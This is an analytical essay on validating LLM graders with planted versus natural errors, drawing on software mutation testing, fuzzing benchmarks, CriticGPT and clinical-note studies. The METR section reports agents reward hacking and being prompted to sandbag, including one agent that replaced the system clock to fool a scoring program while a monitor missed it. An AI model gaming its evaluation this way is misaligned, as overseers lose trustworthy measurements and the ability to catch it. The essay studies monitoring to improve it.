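| Share of work that is faulty | Flags that are right, S = 90% | Flags that are right, S = 50% | Errors in passed work, S = 90% | Errors in passed work, S = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 14% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 61% | 47% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 88% | 81% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| 75% | 99% | 98% | 24% | 61% |

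A developer who checks only the flags might not notice that the grader's sensitivity is 50% instead of 90%. At an error rate of 5%, the lower sensitivity only somewhat reduces the share of flags that are correct. But it makes errors about five times as common in the work the grader passes, which nobody checks.

### Ranges instead of single values

Since the sensitivity to natural errors is so uncertain, it makes sense to give the correction a range of sensitivities, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026) does. People label a small sample of a system's outputs as failures or not, and the grader judges this sample and a much larger unlabelled set. A program then looks for the error rate and the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make the observed counts most probable, keeping the grader's two rates within set ranges.

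The ranges come from the labelled sample. If the grader flagged 18 of the 20 failures that people found, the program can use any sensitivity between about 78% and 94%, the middle 75% of the plausible values. More labels narrow the ranges. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, using the ranges lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that use none. A version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates the rates separately for each group lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels. However, grouping by confidence requires graders to report it sensibly, and many of Ghafouri's graders did not. They gave high values to runs they judged safe, although the prompt had asked for the probability of an unsafe action.

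A wrong range can bias the estimate even when there is plenty of data. The mathematical analysis covers the simplest case, in which the tester fixes each rate at one value. If that value is wrong, more data makes the estimate more stable but doesn't remove the bias. With few labels, a slightly wrong value can still make the estimate more accurate, because it reduces random variation by more than the bias it adds. With enough labels, leaving the rates unrestricted is better. When failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate causes more bias than an equally wrong sensitivity, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

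A test with planted defects could in principle supply the range for sensitivity, although the experiments did not try this. Using the interval of 86% to 93% for 270 catches out of 300 would be risky, because it accounts only for chance in which planted items were drawn. A more cautious tester could use something like the 44% to 100% range for an untested family, though that range is crude and comes from other graders. For the system with 6% of its outputs flagged and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the corrected error rate would be between 3.1% and 7.3%. If the false-alarm rate is known only to lie between 2% and 4%, the range widens to between 2.1% and 9.5%.

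## Seeded and real faults in software testing

Software researchers have large collections of real faults, each with the fix that removed it. Testers of graders mostly lack such collections. Since the 1990s, software researchers have used real faults to check whether tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones.

### Two hypotheses about mistakes

Mutation testing plants only tiny faults, usually one at a time. The justification for this rests on two hypotheses. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that competent programmers make only small mistakes, and the *coupling effect* is that tests which detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too.

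Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* that without these hypotheses, testers would have to plant far more faults. A program with 1,000 places where a tester could make any of five changes has 5,000 mutants with one change but about 12.5 million with two.

A program that computes the discharge of a channel shows how coupling can work. Suppose its only test uses a channel with a hydraulic radius of 1 m. A mutant with the wrong exponent on the hydraulic radius in Manning's equation passes, because 1 raised to any power is 1. To kill the mutant, the tester adds a channel with a hydraulic radius of 3 m. The new test would also catch a much larger fault that the tester never considered. If the programmer had left the hydraulic radius out of the program, believing that a channel's shape has no effect on friction, the result would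 be right at 1 m but less than half the correct value at 3 m.

### Comparisons with real faults

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with both real and hand-seeded faults. The 38 real faults came to light during the testing and use of Space, a program of 5,905 lines from the European Space Agency. The hand-seeded faults were in seven much smaller programs, where ten people had tried to make them as realistic as possible. Andrews and colleagues made mutants of all eight programs by changing constants and operators, negating conditions and deleting statements. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and measured the average share of faults that a set detected:

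| Programs | Mutants detected | Other faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 75% | 77% (real) |
| Seven small programs | 90–99% | 63–93% (hand-seeded) |

In the Space program, mutants were about as easy to detect as real faults. In the small programs, the percentage of hand-seeded faults that the tests detected was on average 22 points lower than the percentage of mutants. Andrews and colleagues concluded that hand-seeded faults are harder to detect than real ones, so experiments that use them make testing methods look worse than they are.

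That conclusion is less secure than it appears from the numbers, because no program in the study had both real and hand-seeded faults. The people who assembled the hand-seeded set had also discarded about 38% of the original faults as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard. The difficulty of the remaining faults may therefore come from this selection rather than from seeding by hand. Testers can make planted errors about as easy or as hard to find as they want, which may also be why Zhu and colleagues could describe artificial errors as generally much easier to find than real ones.

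The close match on Space is also limited because it is between averages, which can agree even if the test sets that kill the most mutants are not the ones that catch the most real faults. Individual sets detected between 65% and 82% of the mutants but between 53% and 97% of the real faults. Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two detection rates.

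A much larger study followed nine years later. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs with 321,000 lines of code in total. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They found a change in which developers had fixed a fault, and removed everything unrelated to the fix. This left two versions of the program that differed only by the fault.
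2. They identified the developers' tests that failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one.
3. They made mutants of the fixed version, in the parts of the program that the fix had changed.
4. They checked whether a test that exposed the real fault also killed any mutants that the developers' other tests had missed.

For 73% of the faults, at least one test that detected the fault also killed additional mutants. Just and colleagues call these faults coupled to mutants. The result partly reflects how much code the tests ran, since a test that executes new lines tends to kill many mutants on those lines, whatever its purpose. Of the 222 tests that executed new lines, 94% killed additional mutants, and the average across all 222 was 28. Of the 258 tests that executed no new lines, only 59% killed any additional mutants, and the average was two.

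That left 95 faults without a coupled mutant. For 25 of them, a stronger version of an existing mutation operator would have helped, such as one that swaps two arguments of a function. Another seven needed a new operator. With all these improvements, the coupled share could rise to 82%. For the other 63 faults, Just and colleagues saw no suitable operator:

| Kind of fault | Number | What went wrong |
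|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 37 | Developers had to rewrite or modify the whole procedure |
| Superfluous code | 7 | For example, a special case made a function stop early |
| Similar function called | 5 | For example, a percentage instead of a cumulative percentage |
| Context ignored | 4 | For example, code read a value directly although another function first checks that it exists |
| Numerical error | 4 | For example, code multiplied two numbers to see whether either was zero, but the product of two tiny numbers can round to zero |
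| Broken rule of a library | 3 | For example, a lookup table received keys that it can't compare reliably |
| One specific wrong value | 3 | For example, one accented letter had the wrong code |

Most of these faults are mistakes about what the program should do, which a small change to correct code is unlikely to reproduce. Some are small edits, such as changing a single name so that the code calls the wrong one of two similar functions, but a tool that tried every possible name would produce too many mutants to manage.

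The four steps behind the 73% figure check whether a test that catches a real fault also kills a new mutant. The coupling effect predicts the reverse, that tests which kill mutants will catch real faults. A different test might kill the same mutant and still miss the fault, so the figure doesn't show how often that prediction holds.

To test the original prediction, Just and colleagues used three tools to generate 35,141 sets of tests. For 194 of the faults, some sets caught the fault and others did not. For 182 of these faults, the sets that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison used only mutants in code that both sets executed. This is good evidence of a connection, but the sets also differed greatly in size.

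### The effect of test-suite size

Larger sets of tests catch more faults of every kind. If each test has a 2% chance of catching a certain real fault, ten independent tests have an 18% chance of catching it and a hundred have an 87% chance. The hundred tests will also kill more mutants, so mutation scores and the number of real faults caught would rise together across sets of different sizes, even if a test's ability to kill mutants were unrelated to its ability to catch real faults.

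Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, measured how much of the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection comes from the size of the test set. They used 231 of the Java faults from the earlier study and 68 real faults in four C programs. For each fault, they sampled 10,000 test sets of random sizes, then repeated the sampling with the size fixed. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 with random sizes, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 with fixed sizes.

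Fixing the size of the test sets can exaggerate the drop in correlation, because sets of equal size have more similar mutation scores, and a narrower range of scores lowers the correlation. Papadakis and colleagues also found that sets with the highest mutation scores can be better at catching faults even when the correlation is weak. They compared the top 10% of sets by mutation score to random sets of the same size. The top sets were significantly more likely to catch the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. Among those faults, the average improvement was 11% for Java and 46% for C.

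The correlation is weak partly because most mutants have little to do with any given real fault. Papadakis and colleagues found that most faults had at least one mutant that behaved very similarly, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total. In *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018), Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues looked for mutants that lead a tester to write a test that exposes a real fault. Only 2% of the mutants that tests can kill did so, but a mutation score gives them all equal weight.

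How readily a grader flags errors is the counterpart of test-suite size. A grader that flags more tends to catch more planted errors and more natural ones. If the two catch rates rise together across many graders, this may show only that some graders flag more than others. A fairer comparison would use graders with similar false-alarm rates, or set their thresholds so that the rates match.

### Bugs inserted to test security tools

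Security researchers need known bugs to evaluate *fuzzers*, programs that feed another program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Real bugs are expensive to collect. One earlier team took about six months to assemble 14 well-documented ones. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA* (2016), describe a system that can insert a serious bug into a program of 13,000 lines in about 15 seconds. It works as follows:

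1. LAVA runs the program on a real input and tracks where each byte of the input goes.
2. It looks for bytes that reach the inside of the program almost unchanged but have little influence on what the program does.
3. It picks a later point where the program reads or writes memory.
4. It adds code that makes the program use a wrong memory address if the chosen bytes have one particular value.

In an example from Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, the program copies data to an address d. After LAVA's edit, it copies the data to d + b if the four bytes of b spell "lava", and to d otherwise. Ordinary inputs almost never contain that value, so the program continues to work normally. LAVA also supplies an input that triggers the bug, which proves the bug is real.

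Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues argue that these bugs are realistic because they are deep inside real programs, but warn that the trigger can favour some tools over others. A fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at once has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of success per guess. If the program instead compares the bytes one at a time, a fuzzer that can detect each partial match needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. The same memory error can be nearly impossible or easy to find, depending on a detail unrelated to how programmers make mistakes. They recommend using a variety of triggers for a full evaluation.

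As late as 2021, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* that nobody had yet studied on a large scale how finding synthetic bugs differs from finding natural ones. Their experiments, with eight fuzzers and 20 target programs, used over 80 years of processor time.

A result in *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021) suggests that inserted bugs can be badly misleading. The fuzzer QSYM found 82 times more bugs than the older fuzzer AFL in LAVA-M, a collection of programs with LAVA bugs. On a Google collection with real bugs, however, it "only detects 26% real bugs". Even if this means 26% of all the bugs there, QSYM would have the same 82-fold lead only if AFL found almost none. A likely reason for the difference is that a LAVA bug is triggered only when the input satisfies a comparison in the code, and QSYM can work out which input does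 that.

### What mutants can still do

Defenders of mutation testing can accept much of this, because they don't need the score to equal the share of real faults that tests catch. Görz and colleagues evaluated four popular fuzzers on seven programs with 141,278 mutations. AFL++, the best of the four, detected 8.8% of them. A score of 100% is impossible, partly because of equivalent mutants. Görz and colleagues use the rate mainly to compare fuzzers and measure improvements. For example, among the mutations that the fuzzer reached, adding a tool that recognises memory errors raised the detection rate from 28.3% to 34.2%.

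They also make a stronger claim, that the number of undetected mutants reliably ranks programs by how many real defects remain. In support, they report that 71 of 100 recent security vulnerabilities were coupled to a mutation. They object to modelling planted faults on past ones because this favours tools that find old kinds of bug and provides less information about kinds that nobody has seen.

Mutants may not rank testing methods in the same order as real faults do. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, compared eight methods for ordering tests to expose faults early, using the same 357 real Java faults and more than 35,000 mutants. On average, the methods scored about 20% better on mutants than on real faults. When the researchers removed trivial and redundant mutants, the scores were about 3% too low, which is close enough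 for many purposes. But for some programs, the methods' ranking on mutants did not correlate strongly with their ranking on real faults. A developer who chose the method that scored best on mutants could therefore choose the wrong one, even if the average score was about right.

The case for mutants is strongest when testers use them to find gaps. If a mutant survives, no test detects that change, and the tester can write one that does. The gap is real even if programmers rarely make that mistake. Similarly, a grader that passes refunds without an eligibility check has a weakness worth fixing, even if nobody knows how often agents skip the check. But concluding that a grader has no serious gaps because it catches every planted error requires an assumption like the coupling effect.

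### Whether the hypotheses hold for AI output

These studies concern faults in programs written mostly by people, and tests that run those programs. A grader often reads text written by a language model and has nothing to run. Both hypotheses therefore need a new argument, and the faults that Just and colleagues could not couple to mutants are a useful guide to where they may fail:

| Error in a model's output | Distance from correct work | Closest software fault |
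|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit, sign or unit | One small edit | Changed constant or operator |
| Missing step | One deletion | Deleted statement |
| Two similar concepts confused | One edit, but one that requires knowledge of the subject | Similar function called |
| Earlier instruction or fact ignored | Often small, but visible only from the context | Context ignored |
| Formula used outside its conditions | The formula and everything that depends on it | Broken rule of a library |
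| Wrong method or premise followed throughout | Most of the answer | Wrong algorithm |

The errors in the first two rows fit the competent programmer hypothesis well, and mutation operators can easily produce them. Those in the middle two rows are small changes to the text, but a fixed rule is unlikely to produce them. Those in the last two rows are not small departures from correct work.

How common each kind is depends on the model and the task. Nearly all the incorrect steps that Gull and colleagues counted were calculation slips, which seems to support the hypothesis, but they counted only steps in solutions with correct final answers. A wrong premise usually leads to a wrong answer, so their sample left out most of the errors that would count against the hypothesis. It is also less plausible for tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where the model may not know an approach that is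 nearly right.

The channel calculation is an example of a large departure. In a very wide river, the banks have little effect on the flow, so engineers can use the water's depth in place of the hydraulic radius. Suppose a model applies this shortcut to the channel 4.8 m wide and 1.35 m deep, where the walls do matter. It sets R = 1.35 m instead of 0.864 m and gets a discharge of 16.69 m³/s, about 35% too high. The resulting velocity of 2.58 m/s exceeds the 2 m/s limit, so the model recommends a stronger lining that the channel doesn't need. Every step apart from the premise is sound, but an editor correcting the solution would have to change the premise, the radius, the discharge, the velocity and the recommendation.

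In a computer program, the same mistake would be a small fault. One line would use the wrong variable, and the computer would carry the result through. In written text, a tester has to change the later lines as well. The tester also has to think of the mistaken premise first, and the usual operators don't include mistakes like treating a narrow channel as a wide river.

A more basic problem is that the coupling effect may not hold for some graders. A software test compares a program's output with the correct value, so a fault that disturbs more of the program usually has more chances to show. But if a grader only checks whether each line follows from the previous one, a simple error can be easier to catch than a complex one. Such a grader would catch a change from 0.864 to 0.884 in one line, because the division would no longer work out. It could pass the whole wide-river solution, because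 the lines agree with one another.

A grader resembles a software test if it has an independent reference answer or calculates the discharge from the width and depth in the problem. It would detect the mismatch between 16.69 and 12.39 without having to identify the mistaken premise. Something like the coupling effect is plausible for such a grader, at least for errors that change the final answer. It is much less plausible for essays, research summaries or advice, where there may be no single correct result and the grader has to check the premise itself.

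The grader that caught most of Mohammadi's planted early stops missed more than half of the natural ones, a small example of coupling failing.

Testers can plant errors of this kind by having a model solve the whole problem from a false premise, rather than by editing a finished solution. They keep the result if a check confirms that it is wrong. The errors will then be consistent from beginning to end, as natural ones can be. However, the set will still contain only premises that someone thought of, and a model that follows a false premise on request may write differently from one that makes the same mistake unprompted.

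## Whether results on planted errors carry over to natural errors

Results on planted errors only partly carry over to natural errors. A grader that far outperforms others on planted errors often outperforms them on natural ones too, but its catch rate can fall by half, and a planted set can fail to reveal a whole kind of error that graders miss. This evidence comes from a few studies that include both kinds of error, and their natural errors are not a random sample because somebody had to find them first.

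### Bugs that people planted and bugs that people had caught

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 model for critiquing code, on two sets of bugs. In the first set, contractors had planted the bugs by tampering with ChatGPT's answers. In the second, ChatGPT had made the bugs itself, and a contractor had already rated each answer poorly and described a clear problem. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average.

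Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on the bugs that people had already caught. Human reviewers wrote thorough critiques more often for the caught bugs, so CriticGPT's critiques were compared with better ones there. Preferences also depend on style and on false complaints. The drop therefore does not prove that CriticGPT was worse at finding natural bugs.

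One version of CriticGPT had the special training but not the final search step, which samples many critiques and picks a long one with a high score. This version missed planted bugs much less often than ChatGPT did, but its critiques on the caught bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the less comprehensive critiques. The critic made fewer and more precise complaints, OpenAI had trained it with less computing power, and it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

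Training on planted bugs still helped with natural ones. On the caught bugs, the same critic did better than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, with fewer false complaints and fewer misses. Critics trained without any tampered code did far worse on both sets, at least according to an automated evaluation.

### Why caught errors are an easy sample

Errors that a person has already caught are natural, but they are the ones that people can catch. Suppose half of a model's errors are easy and half are hard. A person catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and a grader catches 90% and 40%. The grader's sensitivity to all natural errors is 65%. Among the errors that the person caught, four out of five are easy, so the grader's sensitivity to those is 80%. In general,

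sensitivity to caught errors = m + c / h

where m is the grader's sensitivity to all natural errors, h is the person's, and c is the covariance between their chances of catching each error. If the same errors are hard for both, c is positive and the caught errors make the grader look too good. OpenAI's two sets are therefore biased in opposite directions, since contractors kept planted bugs that a critic had missed and natural bugs that a person had found.

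OpenAI also looked at natural errors that people had missed. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had objected to, and a critique can sway its reader. They suggest that the critic finds natural errors that people overlook. They don't measure its sensitivity, because nobody looked for errors in the answers where it reported no problem.

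In another experiment, researchers used test programs to find the errors. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference, because the critic could not spot the bugs. These bugs were natural, and the sample was not limited to bugs that people had noticed, but the researchers had deliberately chosen problems at the edge of the model's ability. The result suggests that critics may miss the errors that matter most as tasks get harder, although the models are from 2024.

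### An agent's own errors on the support desk

The step-checking grader on Mohammadi's support desk missed more than half of the errors in the runs that a live model drove. The reply-only grader, which had looked nearly useless on planted errors, did better on the live runs:

| | Reply-only grader | Step-checking grader |
|---|---|---|
| Paired discrimination, all planted errors | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Natural errors flagged | 11 of 13 (85%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
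| Other live runs flagged | 18 of 47 (38%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Difference between the two live rates | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The figures for planted errors come from an earlier run of the same two sets of instructions. Live runs have no clean parents, so the last row subtracts one rate from the other. With 13 errors, the two graders are too close to rank, but the step-checking grader no longer has its large lead.

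Part of the reason is that the tester planted six families of error in equal numbers, whereas all 13 natural errors were early stops. These occurred in runs where the agent should have passed the case to a person. The agent stopped early in all 10 runs where the shop had already refunded the order, and in 3 of the 10 where the order belonged to another customer. An early stop changes the reply, so the reply-only grader does best on this family.

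The mix of error types does not explain the whole change. If a tester knew in advance that every natural error would be an early stop, they could correct for the mix by using the planted result for early stops alone. For the step-checking grader, that gives 88%, slightly higher than its overall sensitivity of 86% and further from the 46% on live runs. The gap arises within the early-stop family, because the live agent's replies read as though everything were settled and the planted ones did not. The 95% interval for 6 of 13 is 23% to 71%, so small numbers alone are unlikely to explain the gap, although the errors are not independent because ten of them come from the same kind of case.

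The false-alarm rate may not carry over either. The step-checking grader flagged none of the 100 scripted clean runs but 4 of the 47 live runs that the rule-based checker had passed. In each of those four, the agent repeated a tool call. A strict reader could call that an error, and the checker cannot detect errors of that kind. Either the grader raises more false alarms on live runs than on scripted ones, or the "correct" labels on the live runs are less reliable.

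### Prompted and unprompted misbehaviour

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected both natural and planted errors in MALT, a dataset of 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR needed it to check its monitors, which are language models that search an agent's record for behaviour that would spoil an evaluation. The natural errors include 103 runs in which the agent bypassed or ignored the rules of its task, which METR calls generalised reward hacking. The planted errors are 1,505 runs in which METR prompted the agent to sandbag, meaning to underperform on purpose or otherwise sabotage its work. Reviewers also confirmed 1,014 runs as harmless.

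With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless runs, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking, which was mostly natural, and 78% of the sandbagging, which was mostly planted. This comparison cannot show whether planting the errors made the difference, because the behaviours themselves differ. Reward hacking leaves traces in the agent's code, while sandbagging may show up only in its written reasoning. METR also tried to get planted reward hacking and natural sandbagging, but prompting models to hack their rewards did not work well, and a search for natural examples of severe sandbagging found none.

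In the prompted runs, the agents often wrote that the user had told them to sabotage the task, a clue that natural runs would lack. METR had another model remove these remarks. METR also put the reasoning from all the other runs through the same editing step, so that traces of editing would not reveal which runs were planted. METR still warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler.

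The natural examples are also biased. METR found them through suspicious scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the dataset could easily lack reward hacking that produced an ordinary score and none of the keywords. The monitors missed some blatant cases even among those METR found. In one, an agent asked to speed up a program replaced the system clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor rated the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

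### Students' mistakes and models' mistakes

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, compared two sources of error on the same problems. They collected 224 exam solutions by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 mathematics problems, and had language models write another 224 while posing as students. Human experts scored both sets by the same procedure. Four graders then scored every solution, with a reference solution and a marking scheme in front of them. The table shows how often each was off by at least two points:

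| Grader | Model-written solutions | Student solutions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% | 1.1 |

A second expert re-marked 50 of the student solutions. The two experts gave the same score in 82% of cases and never differed by two points, so the solutions were not simply ambiguous.

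The model-written solutions contain no planted defects. Models made the mistakes in them when told to write like a student, so for a grader of AI output these mistakes are closer to natural errors than the students' mistakes are. The study shows that the source of the errors can matter even when the task, the marking scheme and the experts stay the same. This is a concern for testers who use a model to write errors for a grader of human work, and perhaps also for those who pay people to write errors for a grader of model output.

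Mao and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Better instructions did not help. Telling Gemini to verify each solution first raised its rate of large mistakes on student work from 28.7% to 34.8%, and with two marked examples from the same problem, the two best graders still had below 40% exact agreement with the experts. They also rewrote 72 badly graded student solutions in a standard style without changing the reasoning. The grader was still at least two points off on 89% of them, so untidy presentation was not the main cause either. The share that improved may overstate the effect of style, since a grader with erratic scores would improve on some of its worst cases just by grading them again.

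Their preferred explanation is that students make more varied and less predictable mistakes. They converted each mistake into a list of numbers representing its meaning and found that models' mistakes were closer to their nearest neighbours (an average distance of 0.114) than students' mistakes were (0.176). They also fed partial solutions to another language model and recorded the highest probability it gave any token (a word or part of one) in the actual next step. The average was 0.33 for the models' faulty steps and 0.11 for the students'.

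These measurements are good evidence that model-written errors form a narrower sample. They are weaker evidence that unpredictability causes the bad grading, because they only compare the two sets. A stronger test would check whether graders do worst on the least predictable solutions within the student set alone.

### Omissions from clinical notes

Some doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A grader can check the draft against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests such graders with 500 pairs of notes. Each pair has an intact note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs, the copy lacks the main statement of a fact from the transcript, and in the other 202 it contains something added or altered.

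The study's main measure is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the flawed note below the intact one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. (The study calls this paired discrimination, a term Mohammadi uses for a difference in flag rates.) Across eight grader designs built on one model, this share ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. A second model family showed the same pattern. When the best design saw one note at a time, as it would in practice, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones.

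A test set without omissions would have hidden the best design's weakness on them, and the design would have gone into use with a score of 0.94. In published audits, omissions make up between 54% and 86% of all scribe errors. Weighted by those shares, the design's score drops to 0.77 at the low end and 0.68 at the high end. Physician labels do not prevent this problem. The physician-curated errors on which the best design scored 0.83 come from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that contains no omissions because all five of its error types are substitutions.

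The likely cause is that the question "is anything missing?" gives the grader no text to check. The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A multi-step version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt describing the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both are clear improvements, but they still miss most omissions. This also explains why the step-checking grader on the support desk caught every skipped eligibility check. Its instructions listed the required steps, so it did not have to infer them.

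How a tester plants an omission also affects the results. About a third of the facts in the intact clinical notes appeared more than once. Of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed verification, usually because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The best design scored 0.69 when the fact was completely gone, but 0.53 when a full restatement remained elsewhere in the note. A tester who plants only complete omissions would therefore be testing only the easier cases.

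The researchers also tried the graders on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. None of the flagging thresholds from the planted set worked on these notes. After recalibration, the single prompt still caught more omissions than the best of the eight original designs, with half its false-alarm rate. The graders ranked in the same order on natural errors as on planted ones, but their detection and false-alarm rates changed. The researchers' company runs its own grader in production, and the physician who checked many of the results is a co-author, so an independent replication would be valuable.

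### Commutability as a test

Laboratories can test a reference material for commutability. They measure patient samples with two methods, plot one set of results against the other and fit a line. Then they measure the reference material with both methods. If its point is about as close to the line as the patient samples' points are, the material behaves like a patient sample in those two methods. A material can miss the line because its preparation, such as freeze-drying, affects one method's results more than the other's.

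For graders, the two methods become two graders. A batch of errors takes the place of a sample, because a single error gives only a yes or a no. The test has four steps:

1. Collect natural errors that someone found without using either grader, and divide them into batches by task or type.
2. Run both graders on every batch and record their sensitivities.
3. Fit a line that predicts grader B's sensitivity from grader A's, and measure how far the batches scatter around it.
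4. Run both graders on a planted batch of the same size and check whether the result lies within the range that the line predicts.

In a hypothetical example, each of eight natural batches contains 100 errors:

| Natural batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by A | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Caught by B | 41% | 40% | 60% | 53% | 60% | 67% | 70% | 85% |

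The best-fitting line is B = 10 + 0.9 × A, with a residual standard deviation of 4.55 percentage points. If A catches x percent of a new batch, the 95% prediction interval for B is

10 + 0.9x ± 2.45 × 4.55 × √(1 + 1/8 + (x − 55)²/1800)

Here 2.45 comes from the t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, 55 is A's average over the natural batches, and 1800 is the sum of the squared differences from that average.

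Suppose A catches 80% of the errors in a planted set made by fixed rules, and B catches 60%. For x = 80, the line predicts 82% for B, with an interval of 69% to 95%. B's 60% is below that interval, so the two graders do not respond to the planted set as they do to natural errors. The set would also mislead a developer choosing between them, because it puts A ahead by 20 points, although B did at least as well as A on all eight natural batches.

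On a second planted set, written by a model, A catches 70% of the errors and B catches 76%. The prediction for B is 73%, with an interval of 61% to 85%, so this set passes, and a developer can use it to compare the two graders with more confidence. But the set still overstates the graders' average sensitivities to natural errors, which are 55% and 59.5%, by 15 and 16.5 points. Easier errors can raise both graders' catch rates together, which moves the set along the line rather than off it. In the laboratory, a reference material's certificate gives the amount of the substance, and so its position on the line, but nobody can certify how hard an error is to catch.

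A planted set can also pass too easily if there are few batches or few errors in each, because the interval is then so wide that almost any set falls inside it. The tester should therefore decide in advance how large a deviation is acceptable. The simple line also ignores the random error in A's results, which matters more with small batches. The result applies only to the graders tested, and two graders built on the same model may react to planted text in the same unnatural way. False alarms need a separate check that uses ordinary correct work instead of natural errors, and clean parents instead of planted errors.

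None of the studies above report such a test. *RealMath-Eval* has almost the right kind of data for one, with four graders and two sources of errors for the same 14 problems, but its batches would be small. If a grader misjudges 30% of solutions, an error rate estimated from a batch of 16 has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The main difficulty with the test is that it requires natural errors, which the tester lacked in the first place. The test makes sense if a developer can collect a few hundred natural errors once and then use an easily made set of planted errors many times, repeating the test when the graders or the systems they judge change.

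### Whole defect families held out

A second design, which needs no natural errors, tests a grader on kinds of planted error that its developers did not have in mind when they built it.

Developers usually hold back some items for a final test, but those items tend to contain the same kinds of error as the rest. In the study of clinical notes, an automated optimiser wrote some of the grader prompts, and the researchers withheld 47 consultations from it. Testing on these shows whether a prompt works on new consultations, but not whether it works on a new kind of error, because both the withheld consultations and the ones the optimiser used contained omissions.

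To test that, the tester withholds a whole family from everything that shapes the grader, including its instructions, worked examples, training data and thresholds. Closely related families have to be withheld together. For instance, if the test includes skipped eligibility checks, the worked examples should not include skipped customer verification. Once the grader is final, the tester runs it on the withheld family, then repeats the process with a different family left out.

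Suppose a developer does this for six families. On average, the grader catches 92% of a family's errors when the developer could use that family and 70% when it was withheld. The 22-point gain comes from the developer's access to the family. The 70% figure is the better guide for an error that nobody has thought of, though it averages only six results and has the same wide uncertainty as the prediction for an untested family.

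CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among its planted training bugs. The researchers discovered this by comparing its results on planted and natural bugs. A tester could look for the same weakness without natural bugs by withholding whole types of bug from training.

The testers have to invent the withheld families too, so this design cannot cover errors they don't think of. It also does not fix unrealistic wording within a family, which was the main problem with the planted early stops.

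### Finding gaps, ranking graders and estimating sensitivity

Planted errors, like software mutants, are most reliable for finding the kinds of error an evaluator misses. For example, graders miss omissions in clinical notes, and the audits of scribes show that these omissions matter in practice.

A grader's failure to spot planted errors is weaker evidence when a tester generalises from it to other errors. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) took 1,001 scientific answers from Reddit and had a language model reverse a statement or swap a term in each, such as "RNA" for "DNA". When GPT-4o saw an original answer and its altered copy together, it identified the false one only 60% of the time. That is a real weakness, at least for a model of that generation. Wang and colleagues say their findings challenge the reliability of language-model graders for scientific factuality in general.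 But all their errors were planted, and annotators had kept only those that looked plausible, a little under 60% of what the model wrote in the final batch. The mistakes models make when they answer scientific questions themselves could be easier or harder to spot.

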